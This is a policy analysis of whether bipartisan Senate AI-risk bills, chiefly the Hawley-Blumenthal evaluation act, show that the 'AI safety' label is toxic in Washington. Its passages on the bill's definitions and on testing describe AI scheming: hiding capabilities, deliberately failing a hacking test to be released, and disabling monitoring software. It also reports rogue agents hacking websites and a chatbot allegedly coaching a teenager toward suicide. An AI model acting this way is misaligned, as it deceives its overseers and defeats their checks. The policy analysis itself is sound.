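# Bipartisan Senate bills on AI risk as evidence about the AI safety label in Washington

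## The charge that AI safety has a toxic name in Washington

The toxic-brand charge is that AI safety advocates have lost influence in Washington because people associate them with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and with the nickname "doomer". Both critics of the advocates and some insiders make this charge. Yet in 2025 senators of both parties sponsored bills on the dangers of advanced AI, which would be odd if the name were so toxic.

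Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lead the most relevant bills. Hawley, a Missouri Republican and former state attorney general, entered the Senate in 2019. He belongs to his party's populist wing and has built much of his career on hostility to large technology companies. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was Connecticut's attorney general for two decades before he joined the Senate in 2011. Both sit on the Judiciary Committee and have worked together on AI since 2023.

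Their evaluation bill (S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025) would set up federal testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. Their GUARD Act (S. 3062), which other senators joined, would regulate chatbots and bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. By December 2026, the evaluation bill had been in committee for more than a year, while the GUARD Act had cleared its committee unanimously.

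### Effective altruism, the safety community and "doomers"

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria nets and the welfare of farm animals. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the interest in AI instead to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and to early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Some members, the "longtermists", came to believe that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.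 AI safety became a major focus for them in particular, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

Much of the money comes through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Another famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation. The movement's politics also hurt it with Republicans. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left.

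The safety community is the wider group of researchers, nonprofits and funders who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many, but by no means all, have EA ties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay, describes the safety community and EA as distinct but "deeply entangled", because EA steered talent and money into early safety research and many of the field's best-known people still speak at EA conferences and share donors. Others share some of the worries but want no part of the movement. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department who later co-founded the AI testing company Gladstone AI, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that officials had been working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking ...".

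"Doomer" is a hostile name for people who warn that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from the end of 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, reserves the word for people who have become "very confident" that annihilation is the default outcome. Politicians now use it far more loosely. After several AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump attacked "doomers" on social media and called fears of AI a hoax, Scribner reports. Those fears were already common. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cited, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

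### Politico's reporting in 2023

EA money became news in Washington on October 13, 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He also counted much larger grants to institutions, with $97 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than $15 million that year for the RAND Corporation, and $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a public letter on the "risk of extinction from AI". He then described Open Philanthropy's links to two leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on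 Anthropic's board.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the critics in the article, argued that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that existing systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also objected to requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI, which Hawley and Blumenthal had just proposed in a legislative framework. She said only a few firms could meet such a requirement, so it would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed at frontier models would fall on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups with less dangerous systems. He added that many of the group's grantees did not share its concern with catastrophe. Neither side could prove its point about licensing, because no such regime existed.

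Fortune's AI newsletter covered the story within four days in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Bordelon's follow-up at the end of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, focused less on grants than on how the newcomers behaved. It described young, mostly white and male newcomers who shared group houses and talked about the end of the world in a city used to arguing over details. One biosecurity researcher called EA a "cult", and another, who asked for anonymity, spoke of "an epic infiltration". Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft, said he no longer described his own work as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now."

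Both articles describe a movement with a great deal of access. RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. After hearing a RAND scientist and others testify, the Republican senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Several critics wanted anonymity because EA-linked funders paid for their organizations' work, which suggests that they thought the movement was strong. The 2023 reporting is therefore poor evidence that safety advocates lacked influence. But it gave that influence a name and a suspect motive, and some damage followed quickly. By January 2024, VentureBeat noted, members of Congress had raised concerns about a possible research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

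In 2023 the loudest objections came from academics and the left. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil" (quoted in Transformer). From 2025 the hostility came from a Republican executive branch and extended to the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that February that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later a consortium at NIST also dropped "safety" from its name (The National, 2026).

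The work changed less than the names. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, read the institute's new title as a sign that Republicans dislike the word "safety", which they equate with burdensome regulation, but saw no dramatic change in what the office did. The renamed NIST consortium still has groups working on measurement and evaluation, although it now also promotes AI adoption. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* calls AI safety a rare issue with some bipartisan agreement in Washington. Platformer describes administration officials reconsidering their view in 2026 after a powerful new model appeared. Any useful statement of the charge has to allow that people in Washington can dislike the term and still be fairly tolerant of the work.

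### Three forms of the charge

People who call the AI safety brand toxic may be making quite different claims, and a Senate bill is much more relevant to some of those claims than to others.

People who say AI safety has a toxic name in Washington may mean that the label makes its ideas impossible to sponsor. If so, no ambitious senator would sign a bill about, say, loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A single bill that contains these ideas and has sponsors from both parties is enough to refute that claim, though a bill that only protected children from chatbots would not be. It would not refute the weaker claim that the label makes sponsors scarcer than they would otherwise be, because two willing senators reveal little about the other ninety-eight.

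According to the distance form, the ideas can find sponsors, but politicians avoid association with the people and groups who developed them. Dobbe's change of job title fits this, and so does Beall's remark about officials who got there first. A bipartisan bill cannot refute it, because the text does not record who advised on the bill, and a senator could take up an argument from the safety community while avoiding everyone in it. The evidence would have to come from sources such as endorsements, witness lists, the backgrounds of staff, and the sponsors' accounts of whom they listened to.

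The leadership form holds that the label does little harm with most members of Congress but a great deal with party leaders and the White House. Plenty of hostility at the top supports this. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Trump adviser David Sacks had been denouncing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" since at least November 2025 (Roytburg 2025). In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that such attacks can take hold if safety money flows through a tight cluster of EA-styled funding groups, because opponents can easily point at the cluster and raise money against it. He also says that congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no stand on AI, but he attributes this to the sums both sides have spent on elections, which is a different problem from a bad name. Introducing a bill does not refute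 the leadership form, because leaders have no say at that stage. A floor vote that the leaders scheduled, or a president's signature, would count heavily against it.

### How a bill moves through the Senate

Any senator can introduce a bill without permission, and colleagues may cosponsor it. The bill receives a number, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its main subject, normally on the advice of the Senate's parliamentarian.

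The committee's chair then decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill or has other priorities can leave it alone, and most bills get no further than the committee.

A bill that the committee approves goes onto the Senate's calendar, the list of business ready for the floor. By custom, the majority leader chooses which bills to call up, so a bill on the calendar may never get a vote. A bill can pass quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote unless a senator objects. This takes almost no floor time, so it suits uncontroversial bills, and it gives every senator something close to a veto. If someone objects, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. Since either party rarely holds 60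 seats, Leicht concludes that politicians of all political views must be able to explain the case for AI safety to their own voters.

The House must still pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. This must all happen within one two-year Congress. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it must go through the whole process again.

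### How much a bill can prove

A bill's progress, or lack of it, is evidence about the charge only to the extent that the outcome would be more or less likely if the charge were true. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the outcome's probability if the charge is true by its probability if the charge is false.

Suppose someone sees a light in a neighbor's kitchen and wonders whether the neighbor is home. The light is on nine evenings in ten when the neighbor is home, and a timer switches it on three evenings in ten when the neighbor is away. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so even odds become three to one, a 75% chance that the neighbor is home. If the timer switched the light on nine evenings in ten, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the light would not change the odds.

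A toxic label might well keep the evaluation bill in committee, but most bills on most subjects stall there anyway, so the stall is only weak evidence that the label is toxic. The bill's introduction is much stronger evidence against the sponsorship form of the charge, which implies that such a bill would almost never be introduced. It is almost no evidence for or against the distance form, since senators who shun the safety community and senators who welcome it could both have sponsored the same text.

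## What the Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill would do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. Section 4 requires developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing program and give it the information it needs, and bars anyone from releasing such a model without doing both. Section 5 creates the program inside the Department of Energy. A year after introducing the bill, the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

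### Which models the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. People in the field call the total number of operations "training compute" and treat it as a rough proxy for ability, since models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, used the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government.

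To get a sense of the scale, take a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips have to wait for data, so suppose that the cluster manages 40% of it. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

and crosses the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

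Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known data center, an Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the same 40% utilization, it would need about four days.

Published estimates put three models above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the real number is almost certainly higher, and nobody outside the companies can count it exactly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that companies disclose the least about how they trained their most capable systems. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and had estimates above 10²⁶ for only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Its 2026 table adds Grok 4 but has no estimate for most of that year's leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

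The best guide to how much higher is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). Its middle scenario projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in the slow scenario and 80 in the fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures leave out models that companies never announce and count a model and its later variants once. The bill might cover more than these figures count, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system.

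Estimates for individual models show a more awkward problem, which is that training compute and ability have come apart.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes |
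| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | No |

If these estimates are right, the bill would not have covered GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship model when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill. DeepSeek's model used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute but scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability (149.7 versus 147.1, with overlapping margins of error).

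Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the gap to developers' discovery that extra training in step-by-step reasoning, done at the end of the process, could replace much of the initial training on text. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques cut the initial training needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. It expected training runs to start growing again once OpenAI had learned to apply the techniques at full scale, so the threshold may fit later models better than it fit GPT-5.

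Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use. The bill counts only training operations, and it doesn't explain which parts of training count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes.

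Changing the bill's threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This protects developers from a department that might otherwise lower the threshold on its own. It also leaves the number fixed unless Congress acts, in an industry whose largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year.

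### What the program would look for

The program would collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, scheming, the risk that an adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts. The labor market item is closest to Hawley's populism. In his statement for Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, he complained that national security, civil liberties, and labor protections were all taking a back seat to AI.

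The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven alternatives, any of which is enough. Several describe what safety researchers fear, such as a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts attempts to shut it down. Others would cover ordinary faults. One includes any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers a shopping assistant that orders the wrong item. Only the last alternative mentions harm to humanity, and none requires that the developers be unable to correct the system, though the term usually implies this. Such breadth would be a serious flaw in a criminal statute, but it matters less here because an incident carries no penalty. Still, if evaluators logged every bug as a loss of control, Congress would receive alarming figures of little use.

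"Scheming behavior" is a narrower term that means deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. Under this definition, a model would be scheming if it deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills so that its developer would release it.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, and it could change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Writers on the subject usually reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, so the bill's performance threshold, which a system can meet by matching people, is rather low.

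The Hawley-Blumenthal bill deals with AI that deceives its operators, escapes their control and may "pose existential threats to humanity". Much of this vocabulary comes from AI safety research, and the bill has sponsors from both parties. This refutes the claim that the AI safety label is too toxic to attract bipartisan sponsors.

### Disclosure before release

Covered developers must take part in the program and provide the materials it requires on request. These may include the system's code, training data, details of its design and training, and its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are the most sensitive because anyone with them and enough hardware can run a copy of the model.

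The bill bars any person from deploying a covered system unless that person has met these duties. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. This includes open-source releases and apparently even a private trial with one customer. The bill has no grace period and no exemption for models already on the market, although the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill would forbid companies from deploying covered systems during that time, before they had a program to join, though senators could easily fix this in a markup.

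Coyle (2025), a writer on security legislation, worries in *Review*, a commentary on the bill, about developers handing over so much valuable material. He points out that the bill does not stop the Energy Department from sharing the information, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. That act already exempts classified material and trade secrets, which would cover much of what developers submit, and the department has long kept nuclear weapons secrets. Still, a single department holding the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

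A person who breaks either rule faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Withholding information is a violation even if the developer has released nothing.

The minimum fine of $1 million a day would be small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered that November. A violation lasting all 92 days of the quarter would have cost at least $92 million, or about half a percent of revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the minimum fine would have added less than 1% to that. Revenue came to about $185 million a day, so an unlawful release that raised sales by 1% would bring in more than the minimum fine.

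But the bill sets no maximum penalty, so a court could impose a much larger one, and a company that sells to government agencies has other reasons not to break federal law openly. A penalty of $1 million a day would ruin a small firm, but few small firms could train a covered model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which took about five times the threshold amount of compute, cost around $500 million. At that rate, a training run just over the threshold would cost roughly $100 million. That fits the argument Open Philanthropy's spokesperson made in 2023 that rules for frontier models would spare start-ups, though the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls as chips improve. The California law also has a revenue test, which the Senate bill lacks.

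### The Energy Department's program

The program would offer "standardized and classified testing", including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. The red teams making these attempts would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent assessments by outside experts. Each participating developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the evaluators identified, and the department would recommend ways to contain dangerous systems.

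The program must also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or slip out of human control. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program must draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause only requires officials to prepare options, and Congress would have to pass another law to use one. Even so, it is remarkable that a bill whose lead sponsor is a Republican requires officials to plan for nationalizing part of the technology industry.

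The Secretary would have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. If the program opened on its 90-day deadline, the plan could draw on about nine months of testing. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. Because it would also have to account for improvements in efficiency, the department would at least need to consider the weaknesses of the 10²⁶ threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework proposed licensing outright, but this bill would have the department gather evidence before recommending licensing requirements.

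The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Coyle observes that the bill provides no new funding. Serious testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, which the department would have to take from its other work.

### A condition of release with no pass mark

Several press reports described a stricter bill than the one the senators introduced. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and mentioned fines for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described "testing and approval before deployment". The bill contains no safety criteria or approval step. It requires developers to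 participate in the evaluation program and disclose information, but does not authorize the department to block a release based on test results.

Other accounts were closer. Axios wrote that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit models for testing before putting them on the market. The sponsors promised transparency, and Senator Hawley's office described a duty to submit product information before deployment in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

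Suppose evaluators found a new model hiding its abilities and trying to disable the software that monitored it. They would report this to the developer, and it might appear in the next plan for Congress. If the developer had joined the program and answered every request, it could still release the model immediately. By September 2026, some senators were considering much stronger powers. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that negotiators were discussing a separate bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts. That draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

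The evaluation bill sets no pass mark, which also limits what it can prove about the safety label. A senator risks less by sponsoring tests and a study than by sponsoring a power to keep products off the market. The bill shows that members of both parties would put the safety community's fears into legislation, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of acting on those fears.

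### Too little or too much

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving the personal views of an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, welcomes the bill but argues that it would start too late. The post argues that the government needs to know about a system before training begins and before a company uses it internally. A superintelligent system could be dangerous even if it is never sold, and the bill's bar on deployment does not cover a model that stays in the company's custody.

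Under the bill, a developer's duty to provide information does not depend on deployment, and the definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The Secretary could therefore argue that developers must answer questions during training. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which hardly describes a model that has not yet reached that total, and a company could dispute the request on that ground. The more practical difficulty is that developers must provide information only when the Secretary asks for it. They have no duty to announce a training run or a new internal model, so the department might not know there was anything to ask about. The MIRI criticism is largely right on this point, and requiring developers to notify the department would fix most of the problem.

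The same author wanted the plan for permanent oversight to cover superintelligence built abroad, most likely through international agreements that let countries verify one another's compliance. The bill doesn't require the plan to do this, though its proposals for monitoring hardware might later help with verification. The author accepts that domestic oversight could lay the groundwork for agreements with other countries.

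Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had the opposite worry. He called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", a line Reason quoted with approval. He is wrong if he means that the bill lets officials reject a model as unsafe, but the wording supports him better if he means that they could block a release by delaying it. The bill doesn't define what counts as participating in the program or set a deadline for the department to finish its tests. Its only limit on requests for information is that the material be necessary to the program. If the department asked for a company's entire training dataset ten days before a launch, the company could not lawfully release its model until it handed over the data or persuaded a court that the request went too far. An official who disliked a company could seriously harm it this way. Senators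 could remove most of the danger by defining participation and by treating a developer as compliant if the department did not act within a fixed period.

Reason adds that compliance would take time and money that American companies need to stay ahead of foreign rivals, but it gives no estimate. Copying files that a company already holds should be cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The serious burden would therefore be delay, which would depend on how the department used its discretion.

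Coyle accepts that the bill does not let the department regulate AI, but he calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must supply information or pay heavy fines. He is certain that it would grow into active regulation, and notes that nothing in the bill forbids the department to regulate. But an agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and the absence of a ban does not grant it. The plan itself is a stronger argument for his view, because a department that had spent a year writing licensing proposals, with staff and test results to support them, would be well placed to press for a licensing law.

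## Three readings of what the bills show

People who agree on what the evaluation bill would do can still disagree about what its existence shows, and there are three main readings. On the no-penalty reading, a prominent Republican put loss of control and superintelligence into a bill and faced no visible penalty, so the safety label cannot be very toxic. On the unbranded reading, the label is as toxic as people say, and the ideas got into a bill only because they were presented without the label. On the populist reading, the bills grew out of hostility to large technology companies, fear for jobs and anger over children's deaths, so they are weak evidence about the label either way.

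### The no-penalty reading

Nobody has argued this reading in print, so it is a reconstruction. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, from autumn 2025, comes closest. It describes the populist right's turn against the AI industry and quotes staff of several groups that campaign for AI safeguards. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation was optimistic about passing laws because AI had attracted "a sort of unique bipartisan activation". Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI sorted the new skeptics' concerns into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. If she is right, existential threats, the safety community's main fear, are already one of the two concerns that hold the coalition together.

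The best evidence for this reading is that Hawley made his proposal to an audience before which an idea associated with effective altruists should have been hardest to voice. On September 4, 2025, less than four weeks before he introduced the evaluation bill, he told the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right, that "the government should inspect all of these frontier AI systems".

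Hawley did not retreat afterwards either. Solender reported that in September 2026 he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Hawley's ambitions seem to have survived. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described him that January as a potential presidential contender, and Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had him and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, "lining up" to run in the 2028 Republican primary as skeptics of the technology industry. Politicians preparing for a primary do not usually keep a position that repels their own party.

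Other Republicans have since backed similar ideas. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas is sponsoring a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California has joined the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broad regulatory bill called the Frontier Act.

The lack of visible political harm to Hawley is weaker evidence than it seems that the AI safety label isn't toxic. He won reelection in 2024 and will not face Missouri's voters again until 2030. Technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit. Woolf reports that they planned to target AI skeptics in the 2026 midterms, when Hawley was not on the ballot. A toxic label would most hurt a Republican with a difficult primary, and if such a senator quietly declined to cosponsor the bill,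 there would be no public record of it. The label might also have hurt Hawley less visibly, by helping to keep his bill from getting a vote.

### The unbranded reading

Leicht has supplied most of the argument for this reading, though in pieces, and he does not apply it to the toxic-brand charge as a whole. In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), he asked why David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, kept attacking effective altruists when populists worried about jobs were far more hostile to technology. He allowed that old Silicon Valley feuds and the safety movement's own mistakes played a part, but thought people had underrated a simpler cause: "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". He argued that Sacks could therefore attack them without political risk, but that powerful Republicans would have started to question why he was so close to the president if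 he had dismissed worries about jobs or mental health in the same way.

On this reading, the AI safety label attracts abuse because nobody in the governing party will defend the people associated with it. A Republican senator can share their fears without being attacked because he is plainly not one of them.

According to Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, senior administration officials were watching where AI safety funding went and readily dismissed advice they could link to the major funders. He credits the Senate's 99–1 vote that July against a ban on state AI laws to opposition that senators took for genuine, voiced by people like Senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. He doubts it would have carried as much weight if safety groups had been organizing the populist right beforehand. He urged the safety community's funders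 not to build a mass movement because he thought it would make even spontaneous support look paid for.

Mark Beall's career fits this reading fairly well. He mocked "self-promoted" effective altruists in early 2024, and by 2025 he had become president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group that Woolf includes among the industry's critics. Publicly disowning the movement may make it easier for him to raise some of its concerns in Republican offices, though any success he has there may simply reflect his skill at the job.

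Leicht also warned that the label could cut off access altogether. His *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* describes a hypothetical in which an industry super PAC with $100 million phones congressional offices, reminds them how much it can spend on attack ads, and lists policy organizations it would rather they didn't talk to. He argued that most offices would comply because few voters care about frontier safety, so they would gain little by refusing. Child safety groups and unions might then leave AI safety organizations out of their own meetings to avoid attracting the same lobbyists. Leicht said at the time that child safety and labor groups were not yet shutting anyone out.

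The Trump administration had publicly committed itself to leaving AI alone, but it later intervened forcefully after an unexpected source, the banks, warned it about a danger of advanced AI. Leicht said on ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* in August 2026 that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened banks into going to the Treasury, which drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bankers could evidently get officials to listen to this kind of warning. But they could also point to a working model that could do the damage, which safety advocates had lacked in earlier years, and Leicht himself attributes much of the outcome to who happened to be involved.

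The rest of the case is that the senators behind these bills do not control the agenda, and the people who do have been much less receptive. Axios notes that Hawley often breaks with his party and with Trump. When the senators sent their letter in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. A year earlier, Leicht had dismissed the evaluation bill as "congressional self-promotion through floating unlikely bills". He thought senators could talk this way because they did not have to govern, and he was unsure what they would do if they did.

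The bill's wording counts against this reading. A drafter who feared the label would surely have cut "artificial superintelligence" and "existential threats to humanity", which are the first phrases a hostile reader would look for. The reading could still be right if the label attaches to people and their funders rather than to vocabulary. But that version is hard to refute, since any Republican sponsor would count as unbranded for being a Republican, and any who defied the leadership would count as a maverick. Obernolte is a useful test because his record predates his bill. Speaker Johnson chose him to chair a House task force on AI in 2024, so he is hardly an outsider, and his sponsorship of the Frontier Act suggests that interest in regulating advanced AI extends beyond the party's rebels.

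### The populist reading

Hawley's own conference speech is the best evidence for the view that the bills have little to do with the safety community. The speech, which contains the line about inspecting frontier systems, is mostly an attack on transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond the limits of the human body. He begins with Gilgamesh's search for immortality and moves on to the biologist Julian Huxley, whom he accuses of contempt for ordinary people. He then proposes reserving most jobs for humans, giving people property rights in their data, putting "guardrails" on AI companies, and leaving states free to pass their own laws. He gives inspection one sentence, under guardrails, and its purpose is to learn "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". A few lines later he calls protecting children "our lodestar". His office titled its account of the speech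 *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

His later statements have the same emphasis. In a February 2026 interview, he put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. He told Axios that conversations with parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress must act. In June 2026 he attacked Amazon and other AI giants at the Teamsters convention, as Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reported.

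The same month, Hawley (2026) set out the AI policy he wants in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. His argument differs from the warning about loss of control that the title suggests. He calls AI "a tool" and discusses jobs, data centers and safety in turn. On safety, he writes that AI's most dangerous frontier "is not the boardroom or the battlefield. It is your child's bedroom." He tells the story of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him toward it. They testified to Hawley's subcommittee in September 2025, the month Hawley introduced the evaluation bill. The essay ends with C. S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature becomes the conquest of some men by others. Hawley fears that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else, whereas safety researchers also fear AI systems that no one controls. Someone with either fear could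 support inspecting the most powerful models.

The wider populist right is hostile to AI for several reasons, few of which came from the safety community. Woolf describes a split between Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, and nationalists who had already fought them over visas for foreign engineers. Some of the objections are religious. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks the main issue for evangelicals is "man's place in the cosmos". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, simply does not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

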